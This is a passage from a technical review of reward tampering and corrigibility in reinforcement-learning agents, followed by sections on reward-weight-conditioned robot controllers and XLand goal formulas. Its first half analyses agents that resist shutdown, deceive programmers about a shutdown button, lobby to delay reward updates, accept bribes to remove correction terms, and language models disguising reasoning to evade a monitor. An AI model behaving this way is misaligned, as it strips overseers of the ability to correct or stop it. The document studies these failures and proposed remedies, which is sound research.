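The TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist the correction but has no reason to help with it. If the correction required the agent to take a one-step detour, the agent would compare 9 with 10 and skip the detour. It would also crush the diamonds at step 3 if that helped it move rocks faster. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that cares only about its current objective may leave itself unable to achieve the next one.

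Protecting a goal and accepting corrections to it are therefore different safety properties, and a design can have one without the other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Everitt and other co-authors that self-modification is harmless when an agent judges futures by its current utility function. A utility function scores whole outcomes, whereas a reward function scores single steps. "Harmless" means that the agent will not corrupt its own goal. The TI-considering agent in the table is harmless in this sense, and for the same reason it keeps the user from correcting a mistake.

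The standard agent has reason to resist people too, because it can collect its 16 only if nobody stops it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering later gives a capable reward maximiser reason to avoid shutdown now, and to hide its intentions until it can no longer be stopped. This reason weakens as tampering takes more steps or loses more reward. The standard agent in the example would tamper if it took up to four steps in all, but not if it took six. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) computes optimal behaviour in small gridworlds that contain a tamper button. In one of these worlds, tested in two settings, the optimal agent pressed the button once or twice when there was no penalty, and stopped when the penalty per press exceeded 0.0114 of reward in one setting and 0.035 in the other. These thresholds are low because tampering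 gained the agent little reward in those worlds. An agent that could set its own reward to any number would accept a far larger penalty.

### False information for an honest function

An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as diamonds. Optimising the current reward function does not prevent this, because that function gives the pictures a high score.

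Their remedy, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. To predict the world well, the agent has to track where the real diamonds are, since the pictures may come off later. Its beliefs would then include no extra diamonds, so the pictures would add no reward. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, an obstacle that Hubinger's MuZero proposal also faced.

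### Paying an agent for the switch

Another approach lets the agent foresee the change but compensates the agent for any loss the change would cause. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. If the AI cares about surviving, it will try to seize the detonator before it misbehaves. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

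Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, whose outcome 1 triggers the explosives and whose outcome 0 does not. In worlds where X comes out as 1, Armstrong replaces the AI's utility u with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

E₁ and E₀ are the sets of worlds with the same history up to X in which X comes out as 1 and 0 respectively. U is the average utility over a set. The correction subtracts the utility the AI expects if the explosives go off and adds the utility it expects if they do not, so its expected utility is U(E₀) either way. Armstrong proves that the probability of X coming out as 1 does not affect the decisions an agent maximising v makes before X.

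The designers need the ability to edit u and an event whose probability stays fixed. If the AI worked out in advance that X could not come out as 0, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also warned that an AI that rewrites itself might undermine the correction, for example by assigning higher utility to defecting in situations that X does not cover.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to an agent with a shutdown button in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Most utility functions give an agent reason to resist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists shutdown whenever it expects more value from continuing.

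In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that favours shutting down, U_S. The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent then expects 7. If deceiving the programmers reduces the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the value of normal operation to 9, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it deceives them. If shutdown were worth much more than normal operation, the agent would try to get the button pressed, perhaps by misbehaving to alarm the programmers.

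Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

In the example, f is 10 − 4 = 6 if the agent behaves honestly and 9 − 4 = 5 if it deceives. With this correction, honesty is worth 10 and deception is worth 9, whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would press it.

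The designers found two faults in their design. One is that the agent won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that shutdown works. If it is writing software for construction machinery and can save a moment's effort by leaving out the stop command, it will leave it out. It expects full compensation once the shutdown button is pressed, so it doesn't care what the machinery does after that.

The design also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its own button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, so it does. Soares and colleagues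 thought that counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened without a press might fix this. They considered the missing stop command harder to fix, because the compensation causes it.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, replied that agents neglect shutdown partly because the model places their reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so they have no reason to protect it. When Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, the agent protected it, including the part that applies after the shutdown button is pressed.

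Holtman's simulations of a car factory show the limits of this protection. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol car production. When a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to delete its correction term, it refused four cars and accepted six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but it would also make the agent easier to blackmail, since giving in to even an unlikely threat to its reward function would be worthwhile. The agent was also indifferent to whether it built a second assembly line that nobody could stop, until Holtman added another term that penalised losing the means to do well after the button was pressed. Even then, it had no reason to put a stop function in a line that built only petrol engines, because the reward function counted only finished cars.

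### An input terminal for the reward function

A shutdown button allows one change, which the designers specify in advance. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives the agent an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function at any time. A fixed *container* function looks up the latest upload, the *payload* function, and uses it to score each step. On its own this would produce a standard agent, with reason to talk people into uploading a generous function and out of uploading a strict one. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term to the reward for the step at which the payload changes from p to i:

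reward = i(x, x′) + V_p − V_i

Here x and x′ describe the world before and after the step. V_p is the return an agent permanently devoted to p could expect from that point, and V_i is the same quantity for i.

In the car factory, the agent works for 25 steps and can build 10 cars in each. The first payload gives a reward of 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After step 6, people will upload a payload that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2 and leaves the reward for an electric car unchanged. In a step, the agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. This example assumes that one round of lobbying delays the upload by one step, and it ignores discounting.

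Without the balancing term, an agent that never lobbies earns 6 × 20 + 19 × 10 = 310. If it lobbies once, it earns 318, because it loses 2 by giving up one petrol car and gains 10 from a step worth 20 instead of 10. With the balancing term, the agent also receives 19 × 20 − 19 × 10 = 190 at the upload after step 6, for a total of 500, which is what 25 steps of petrol cars would have earned. Lobbying once reduces the total to 498. In Holtman's simulations, the agent without the balancing term lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and the agent with it never did.

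Holtman proves that the balanced agent always chooses the same action as an agent permanently devoted to the latest payload, provided that the terminal correctly records the previous payload. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls future uploads, under the further assumption that the copy of the payload in the agent's processor affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption does not cover the physical terminal, which the agent might take apart for spare parts.

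Holtman's agent, the TI-ignoring agent and the corrected agent of Soares and colleagues all plan as though the change will never come, which has disadvantages for all three. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness", after civil servants who apply a policy faithfully until it ends. In one simulation, the agent stopped production at step 6 to build extra petrol car equipment, which it never used because the upload came straight afterwards. In another, it neglected maintenance on its electric car equipment, which broke at step 10 and left it idle for the rest of the run. Adding a penalty for this neglect to the payload function fixed the maintenance problem.

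The balancing term can also bring lobbying back. In a second version of the factory, people who see the agent ignore an upload will sabotage its petrol car equipment three steps later. The agent never ignores an upload, but V_p describes a future in which it does, and that future now includes the sabotage. The compensation no longer makes up for everything the agent loses, and at intermediate levels of lobbying power (0.4 to 0.8 steps of delay per round) the agent lobbied for a later upload. It did not lobby at 0.3 or at 1.0 and above. An agent proven to be indifferent to the signal from its terminal may therefore still try to influence the people who use the terminal.

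### Corrections as evidence, and a reward for accepting them

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's correction as information. Such an agent is uncertain which reward function the designers intend and tries to maximise the intended one, so it comes closer to cooperating with the user than an agent that is indifferent to correction. In the rocks example, it would go to the user as early as it could, even if that meant a detour, because it would expect to do better once it knew whether to deliver rocks or diamonds.

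The weakness is that the designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended function. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns what maximises people's inner satisfaction and concludes that the answer is drugs. It would listen to people to learn which drugs satisfy them most, but still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

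Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a construction that does not depend on the agent trying to maximise what people want. Hudson gives the agent a free option to refuse any update, then pays it as though it had refused, with a small bonus δ for accepting. For an action a in state s, the reward is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates
Q(s, a with refusal) if it refuses them

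Q is the return the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused the update. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

In the rocks example, refusing the correction and delivering rocks is worth 10 by the original function, and spending a step to block the user is worth 9. With a bonus of δ = 0.1 for accepting, delivering rocks and accepting the correction is worth 10.1, delivering rocks and refusing is worth 10, and blocking the user is worth at most 9.1. The agent therefore delivers rocks and accepts the correction, although accepting was worth only −2 under its original goal. Because refusing takes no effort, the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing.

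Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible for any original goal that does not value having a particular goal. The agent also loses no performance before people request an update, as long as actions have the same consequences whatever goal the agent holds. The guarantee does not cover cases where the agent can prevent updates at no loss to itself, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the update channel causes it at least a slight loss. Because Q still describes a future in which the original goal survives, the agent would presumably build equipment just before a correction makes that equipment useless.

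A learning agent could have trouble estimating Q. If it always accepts updates, it never finds out what would have happened if it had refused, so it can't correct a bad estimate from experience. Hudson reports that the method worked in gridworlds, where standard training produced agents that were not corrigible. In another experiment, writing a version of the method into the prompt made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown by a monitor. This is weaker evidence for the theory than training a model on the transformed reward would be, because it shows only that the models followed an instruction.

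### From ideal planners to trained networks

All these proofs concern agents that maximise a stated objective, but an RL-trained agent need not be what Wei Dai calls a reward-maximiser. The proofs apply most directly to systems that plan with an explicit objective function. For other agents, they can identify behaviour that training would reinforce if the agent came across it.

The training algorithm can affect how an agent responds to correction. SARSA, a standard RL algorithm, estimates an action's value partly from the action the agent actually takes next, so if a correction changes later behaviour, the estimate reflects that change. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. If so, two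 agents with the same reward function could learn opposite responses to a user who tries to correct that function.

Ordinary simulators cannot test whether an agent will tamper with its reward, because the agent cannot affect the channel that delivers it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where physical objects store the reward instead, usually as the distance between two blocks along one axis. If the reward is 1, the system places the second block one unit from the first. An agent rewarded for collecting apples can also bump into the blocks and change the reward it learns from. Moving the second block falsifies the reward only until the system next writes a value, whereas moving the first falsifies every later reading. The researchers built the platform to test agent designs before anyone uses them where tampering matters.

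*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts current-function optimisation to learning agents. The agent keeps a learned model of its reward and an estimate of future return. When a new experience brings a reward that the model did not predict, the agent makes two temporary copies of itself and trains one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using its current estimates, and learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

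The method was tested on a version of rocks and diamonds in which, at each step, a diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 and a rock gives −1. Pressing a switch makes each rock appear to give 10 instead. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to exploit the switch. The filtered agent rejected experiences that would have led it to favour rocks, and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 training runs each. This is the best evidence so far that the idea works for trained networks and not only for ideal planners.

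The method requires the agent to start with good estimates of true return. In the gridworlds, the researchers first trained the agent in a version without the switch, so that its estimates reflected the real task before it encountered the fake reward. In the main experiments, they also scored the copies using each world's true rules, which a real system would have to learn. They prove that if the agent's estimates of true return are never off by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would reduce true return by more than 2ε, but an agent whose first estimates are wrong has no such guarantee.

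People would also want to change the reward function when the agent's first estimate is wrong. Suppose the agent started with the mistaken function that rewards rocks, and the user then corrected it. Experiences with the corrected reward would push the agent towards diamonds, but the filter would discard those experiences because the agent's current estimates would score that behaviour as worse. The filter cannot distinguish a correction from tampering, so this agent would protect a mistaken goal just as the TI-considering planner does.

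The choice between Rₜ and Rₖ also arises for a reward-conditioned policy. If the policy's specification never changes within a training episode, training never rewards the policy for preventing or causing a change. If the specification can change partway through, the designers have to decide which version to use to score the remaining steps. Using the specification in force at each step would reinforce any behaviour that brings about a specification that is easier to satisfy, while using the original would reinforce any behaviour that keeps people from changing it.

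## Robot controllers that take reward weights as an input

The reward for a walking robot usually combines many terms, such as speed, posture, energy use and smoothness, and small changes in their weights can produce a very different gait. If the robot shakes or falls outside the simulator, engineers normally have to adjust the weights and train again, which can take days. To avoid this, engineers have trained policies on varying weights, supplied as an input, so that they can adjust the weights on the finished robot.

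### A reward made of components

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

r_ψ(s, a) = f(ψ, c₁(s, a), …, c_k(s, a))

Each component cᵢ measures one thing about the step, such as the robot's speed. The function f combines the components, and the parameters ψ set how much each one counts. Usually f is a weighted sum, Σψᵢcᵢ, or a product of powers, Πcᵢ^ψᵢ. The designers define the task by choosing one setting of ψ, the nominal parameters ψ*.

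Suppose a four-legged robot has two components, its speed and the negative of the energy it uses, and can either trot or gallop.

| Gait | Speed | Energy used | Reward under ψ* = (1, 0.25) | Reward under ψ = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Gallop | 4 | 5 | 2.75 | −1 |

The robot should gallop under the nominal parameters, but trot if the energy weight is multiplied by four. Galloping is better when 4ψ₁ − 5ψ₂ > 2ψ₁ − ψ₂, that is, when the energy weight is less than half the speed weight. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the best gait is the same for (4, 1) and (1, 0.25).

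### Many rewards from one stream of experience

Nauman and colleagues call their method RCRL. It trains one network on many settings of ψ, although the robot only ever acts under ψ*. The training algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The policy receives the state and ψ*, and the robot acts.
2. The algorithm stores the state, the action, the next state and the value of every component.
3. It draws a batch of stored steps and picks a ψ for each one, using ψ* for half of the batch and alternatives for the other half.
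4. It recomputes the reward for each step from the stored components and the chosen ψ.
5. It updates the critic and the actor, both of which receive ψ alongside the state.

The critic learns to predict r_ψ plus the discounted value of the next state under the same ψ, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly for that ψ.

Suppose the robot in the example gallops once and the algorithm stores the components (4, −5). The algorithm can later pair this step with different weights. With ψ*, the reward is 2.75, so the critic learns that galloping is good when energy counts for little. With (1, 1), the reward is −1, so the critic learns that galloping is bad when energy counts for a lot.

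This is *off-policy* learning, in which an agent learns about one way of behaving from data produced by another. It works only if the data include the relevant behaviour. To learn that trotting earns 1 under (1, 1), the critic needs examples of trotting. A robot that is learning to gallop will probably trot at some point, but it may never produce behaviour that is useless for its nominal task.

Nauman and colleagues created some alternative rewards by multiplying each nominal weight or exponent by a factor between 0.25 and 4. The sampling code in their appendix draws all the factors in a set either from below 1 or from above 1, so the ratio between two weights changes at most fourfold. In the trotting example, the ratio of the energy weight to the speed weight would range from 0.0625 to 1, which includes the switch point at 0.5. They took the other alternative rewards from different tasks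 for the same robot body, such as standing and walking when the nominal task is running.

### Better performance on the original reward

The first experiments measured performance under ψ* alone. Nauman and colleagues added RCRL to three existing training algorithms and tested it on 23 single-task environments, 33 tasks in multi-task training and 9 tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. RCRL improved on the original algorithm in each group. In multi-task training, for example, simulated dogs reached about 75% of the maximum score after only 150,000 steps.

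These gains do not show that anyone can steer the agent. Nauman and colleagues compare the alternative rewards to data augmentation. For example, an image classifier that trains on cropped and rotated copies of its training images becomes more accurate on ordinary ones.

They also ran a version that recomputed rewards the same way but did not give the network ψ. Performance fell by up to 40%, and fell further when the alternatives were whole other tasks. The two-gait example suggests why. If half of the updates use ψ* and half use (1, 1), a network that cannot tell them apart learns the average reward, which is 1.375 for trotting and 0.875 for galloping. It would therefore trot, which is wrong under ψ*. The full network performs better because it uses ψ to distinguish the rewards.

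### Changing the reward after training

The steering experiments used three simulated robots. For a running cheetah, each alternative reward favoured a particular speed between 0 and 12, while the nominal reward only encouraged going fast. For a one-legged hopper, each alternative favoured a particular height between 0.30 and 0.70, while the nominal reward mildly discouraged heights below 0.6. For a walking humanoid, the alternatives multiplied the effort penalty by factors from 0.0625 to 16.

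After a million steps of training, Nauman and colleagues froze the networks and changed only the reward input. The RCRL agent adjusted its speed, height or effort to match, and performed comparably to an agent that had trained on all of these rewards. An agent trained in the ordinary way could not adjust. The hopper and cheetah results are more impressive because some of the new rewards, such as one for running slowly, conflict with the nominal reward.

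This is good evidence of a referenced goal. Nauman and colleagues call the test "zero-shot" because the agent had no further training and had never acted under the alternative rewards. However, it had trained on all of them off-policy, so the test does not show how it would handle an unfamiliar reward. This version of RCRL looks up a learned code for each reward function in a table, so people can select only rewards that are already in the table. The version for camera images takes the multiplying factors as numbers, but the researchers tested it only under the nominal reward.

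In a harder test, agents moved between eight humanoid tasks, such as walking, running and clearing hurdles. Each agent trained on one task for a million steps, with the rewards for the others as alternatives, and then switched to another. For the best pairs of tasks, agents reached up to 40% of optimal performance immediately and up to 90% after 250,000 more training steps. Transfer between other pairs was much worse. Switching was difficult partly because the scenery changed along with the reward, and the policy had no direct information about obstacles.

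Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL may struggle to learn behaviour that is rare in the nominal data. They also have no principled way to predict which alternative rewards will help each other and which will interfere.

### Earlier agents with adjustable weights

The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate score for each objective instead of adding them up in advance. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) describes a single network trained across all linear weightings of the objectives. Training reuses stored experience under newly sampled weights. RCRL differs mainly in collecting all its experience under one nominal reward.

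How an algorithm picks the new weights for old experience matters. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends relabelling because an agent otherwise learns about each weighting only from data it collected under that weighting. But *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hopper that falls over within a few dozen steps. If the algorithm relabels those steps with the trade-off the hopper achieved, that narrow trade-off replaces every weighting the trainers requested. RCRL should avoid this problem because it draws the new weights independently of what the robot achieved.

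In *Hindsight Reward Tweaking via Conditional Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2021) tuned the policy's reward-weight input after training. They trained three simulated robots with the weight on forward motion fixed at 1 and the other weights varying by up to 20%, or 5% for the four-legged robot. They then froze each policy and searched for the input that made the robot travel farthest. With the best inputs, the policies outperformed those trained with the default weights on all three robots, even when the default policies received extra training to compensate for the search. In other experiments, varying the weights too widely during training significantly reduced performance.

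Distance was not one of the weights. The researchers adjusted the weights until the robot did what they wanted, whether or not the final weights described that behaviour. This is a good way to improve a robot, but it is weaker evidence that the policy understands its reward specification.

### Tuning a robot while it moves

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Disney Research, trained characters to imitate recorded human motion. The reward has seven components, including upper-body, lower-body and foot accuracy, and smoothness of movement. Accuracy and smoothness conflict, because precisely imitating a fast dance makes the joints jitter. At the start of each training episode, the researchers drew seven non-negative weights that add up to 1 and gave them to the policy as input.

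They then used the policy on a two-legged robot. The real robot jittered more than the simulated one while dancing, and raising the smoothness weight reduced this. For a double pirouette, they changed the weights during the movement, putting a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up spin, and on smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about a day. Training the policy takes about five days, so retraining it for each attempt would have been impractical.

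The weights stayed fixed throughout each training episode, so the policy had not been trained on changes in the middle of a pirouette. Changing them still worked in this case, probably because the policy chooses each action from the current state and weights, and both were similar to those in training.

People sometimes describe *Walk These Ways*, a well-known controller for a four-legged robot, as another example of adjustable reward weights, but its weights are fixed. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, let an operator change target values inside the reward terms. One term, for instance, is

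−0.2 × (body height − requested height)²

The operator chooses the requested height but cannot change the 0.2. The operator has eight settings of this kind, which also cover the timing of the feet, the stepping frequency, the body's pitch, the width of the stance and how high the feet swing. RCRL's tests with the cheetah and the hopper changed a target speed or height, so they were closer to this than to reweighting.

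Margolis and Agrawal trained the robot only on flat ground. An operator then got it up stairs by setting its feet to lift higher, and under a bar 22 cm from the ground by setting its body lower. A controller without these settings could not get under the bar because it had learned only one body height in training. Changing the settings could also reduce energy use, although none of them specified it directly. In simulation at 1 metre per second, trotting used 24 joules per second, compared with 35 for the controller without settings and 43 for pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. However, the controller with settings sprinted more slowly on flat ground than the one without.

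Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, argue that operators should choose what a robot prioritises and leave the gait to the policy. Their four-legged robot takes three weights, for following commands, stability and energy efficiency. Posture, foot contact and other requirements of walking go into a fixed term:

reward = w₁ × tracking + w₂ × stability + w₃ × efficiency + fixed term

With this design, the simulated robot fell in 6% of difficult tests, compared with up to 21.8% for alternative designs. On the real robot, changing only the weights from a balanced setting reduced energy use by up to 30.4%, position error by up to 38.7% and the largest tilt of the body by up to 59.0%. Each figure is the best case for one objective, and each setting had only five trials, but the changes are large and in the intended direction.

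*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) rewards a humanoid for keeping to its commanded velocity and for moving with any force applied to it. The weights on these two components determine whether the robot holds its course or gives way when somebody pushes it. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two weights, one for moving and one for keeping a loose load in place. The adjustable reward caused a problem in training. The usual method gives a robot harder terrain once it covers enough distance, but a robot that has been asked to protect its load walks cautiously and covers less. The method can then make the terrain easier even though the robot is doing what it was asked to do.

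A single policy trained for every weighting may do worse at each one than a policy trained for that weighting alone. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) cites evidence of this, and AMOR's policy earned less total reward at equal weights than a policy trained only on equal weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. RCRL's gains show that this loss of performance is not inevitable, perhaps because RCRL devotes half of every batch to the nominal reward.

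### Measuring whether behaviour follows the weights

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual measures in this field can give a good score to an agent that ignores its reward weights. The most common measure, hypervolume, is the size of the region of outcomes that the agent's results match or beat.

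Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which result. Suppose an agent receives speed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and its scores for speed and efficiency are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), respectively. Its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 6. A second agent that produces the same results in the opposite order, moving slowest when people ask for the most speed, also has a hypervolume of 6.

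De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between each weight and the return on its component. This gives 1 for the first agent and −1 for the second. The measure has a good mathematical basis. Let J(π) be the list of returns a policy π earns on each component. Suppose π is optimal for weights w, and π′ is optimal for weights w′, which are the same except that weight i is higher by δ. Then

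w · J(π) ≥ w · J(π′)
w′ · J(π′) ≥ w′ · J(π)

and adding the two inequalities gives

δ × [Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π)] ≥ 0

If a policy maximises the reward its weights specify, raising one weight alone cannot reduce the return on that component. An agent whose return on that component does fall is not following its weights properly.

For PROMO's robot, the average correlation over 100 settings in simulation was 0.843. Even a perfect agent might not reach a correlation of 1, because PROMO's weights add up to 1. Raising one weight lowers the others, and the balance between those others also affects the result.

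### What the weights reveal about the agent

If behaviour follows the weights, people can use them to predict roughly what a robot will do, for example that it will give up some speed to save energy. For more detailed predictions, they need to know more than the weights.

Equal weights do not make the reward terms equally important in AMOR, because it multiplies the terms by fixed scales before applying the weights. For the robot, it multiplies errors in joint angles by 7 and changes between successive actions by 1.5. PROMO's weights leave out the fixed term, so a weight of 1 on efficiency does not mean that the robot is rewarded only for efficiency. Mousa and colleagues hide this term on purpose, because operators have no use for a control that makes the robot walk badly. Hiding it makes the weights easier to use, but they describe the objective less completely.

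The weights also describe the reward used in training, which may differ from what the policy learned. This is the R and R′ problem again. RCRL is especially prone to it because all its data come from one nominal task, in which two reward components may always rise and fall together.

Alegre and colleagues tried to use AMOR's weights to interpret a different reward. They trained a second network to choose the weights from moment to moment, and rewarded it using a *discriminator*, a network trained to tell simulated motion from recorded human motion. Nobody can read a discriminator's criteria directly, so the researchers looked at which weights the second network chose to earn its reward. The weights on tracking rose sharply when the character threw two punches, which makes sense, but the weight on velocity rose when the character was standing still, which is harder to explain. Changing the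 number of frames given to the discriminator also changed the weights, and the researchers say it is difficult to draw conclusions from the difference.

The chosen weights reduced the average joint error to 9.55 degrees, from 10.02 with equal weights. But they are the weights that make this particular policy produce convincing motion, and a policy that responded differently to its weights would need different ones to score well with the same discriminator.

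### Weights outside the trained range

A weight outside the trained range can still specify a behavior that the policy has learned. In the trotting example, (8, 2) has the same ratio as the nominal (1, 0.25) and so specifies the same gallop. A network that has never received numbers that large might still respond badly, but the user can avoid this by dividing both weights by 8. If the ratio itself is outside the trained range, however, it may require a gait that the policy never learned.

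Wei and colleagues searched outside the range of weights used in training. For two of their robots, the weights ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 in training, but from −1 to 3 in the search with one of the two training algorithms. A negative weight on a penalty rewards whatever the penalty was meant to discourage. The search could safely include such settings because it kept only those that made the robot go farther. This does not show that giving the policy a weight of 3 produced the best behaviour under a reward with that weight. *MODULI* (2024), which studies agents trained on recorded data, reports that existing methods generalise poorly to weightings missing from the data and produce policies that do not match the requested preferences. It proposes adding a network component that learns the direction in which behaviour changes as the weights change, and uses this to extend the policy beyond the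 recorded range.

AMOR's training only partly avoids the problem. Its weights can cover every possible trade-off between the seven components, but they rarely put nearly all the weight on one. When seven weights that add up to 1 are drawn uniformly, the chance that a particular one exceeds x is (1 − x)⁶. A given component therefore has more than half of the total weight in about 1.6% of episodes, and more than 90% in about one episode in a million. A user who turns one control almost all the way up is asking for a trade-off that the policy has had little training on.

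A weighted sum cannot select some trade-offs, whatever the weights. Suppose a robot has three possible gaits, with scores for speed and efficiency of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Only the middle gait is moderately good at both. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on efficiency, it scores 4, while the others score 10w and 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, so the middle gait never has the highest score. Alegre and colleagues say that this problem is not typical of robot control. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) avoids it by having the user request specific returns, such as (4, 4), instead of setting weights. This resembles a Decision Transformer, except that a separate return for each component partly specifies what the agent should achieve.

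### Behaviour that no component describes

A user can sometimes make a robot quieter by changing its reward weights, even if no component of the reward measures noise. Raising AMOR's smoothness weight audibly reduced motor noise. Similarly, Margolis and Agrawal's operators tipped a ball off the robot's back by changing its pitch, although no part of the reward involved a ball. In both cases, a person found a control that happened to produce the result they wanted. The policy was still acting to move smoothly or match the requested pitch, and it would have continued to do so even if that had stopped producing the result.

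Self-driving cars show what happens when a gap in the reward goes unnoticed. Researchers train simulated cars among copies of themselves, giving each copy its own reward weights so that cautious and aggressive drivers share the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives each car twelve weights, including ones for comfort, progress and red lights. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) confirm that this produces the intended variety of driving styles. They also find that their cars exploited the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. An operator could use the existing weights to make such a car more cautious in other ways, but not to make it obey a stop sign.

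The reward hacking at traffic lights is the closest evidence in these experiments on whether access encourages gaming. Nothing suggests that the cars exploited the reward because they could see their weights, since a policy trained on a fixed reward with the same flaw would have had the same incentive. The policies also had no opportunity to tamper with their reward settings. AMOR and PROMO keep the weights fixed within each training episode. Margolis and Agrawal change the settings partway through an episode and score each step by the current settings, which could in principle reinforce behaviour that leads to easier requests. But a random process chose the settings and the robot could not affect it, whereas a robot could affect the settings if they were chosen by an operator who reacts to what it does.

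Even with adjustable weights, designers still have much of their original work to do. They have to write the reward components, and now they also have to choose a range of weights for training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes this criticism of GigaFlow, the driving system that popularised the approach, where designers had to tune a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward. Adding a new component later requires further training, unless the agent can accept an entirely new reward function.

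## Game-playing agents given their goal as a logical formula

Adjustable reward weights only let people rebalance components that the designers have written. A logical formula can express goals that nobody wrote in advance by combining simple conditions. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents this way in XLand, a family of 3D games in which each player receives its own reward function as a formula.

### A goal and the reward it yields

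In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built XLand from small worlds with ramps, coloured floors, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Up to three players share a world for 900 steps, or about two minutes. At each step an agent receives a first-person image, readings of the forces on any object it is holding, and its goal, but not its reward or the other players' goals.

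A goal consists of relations such as "hold", "near", "on" and "see", each of which is either true or false at a given moment. Relations joined by "and" (∧) form an option, and options are joined by "or" (∨). The symbol ¬ means "not". One of the paper's examples comes to

g = [hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow sphere)]
∨ [near(me, yellow sphere) ∧ see(me, opponent) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow sphere)]

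Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the reward in state s is

r_g(s) = max over options of (min over the relations in that option)

so the agent earns 1 whenever every relation in at least one option is true. Five moments from a game might go like this:

| I hold purple | I am near yellow | I see opponent | Opponent holds yellow | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
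| no | yes | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
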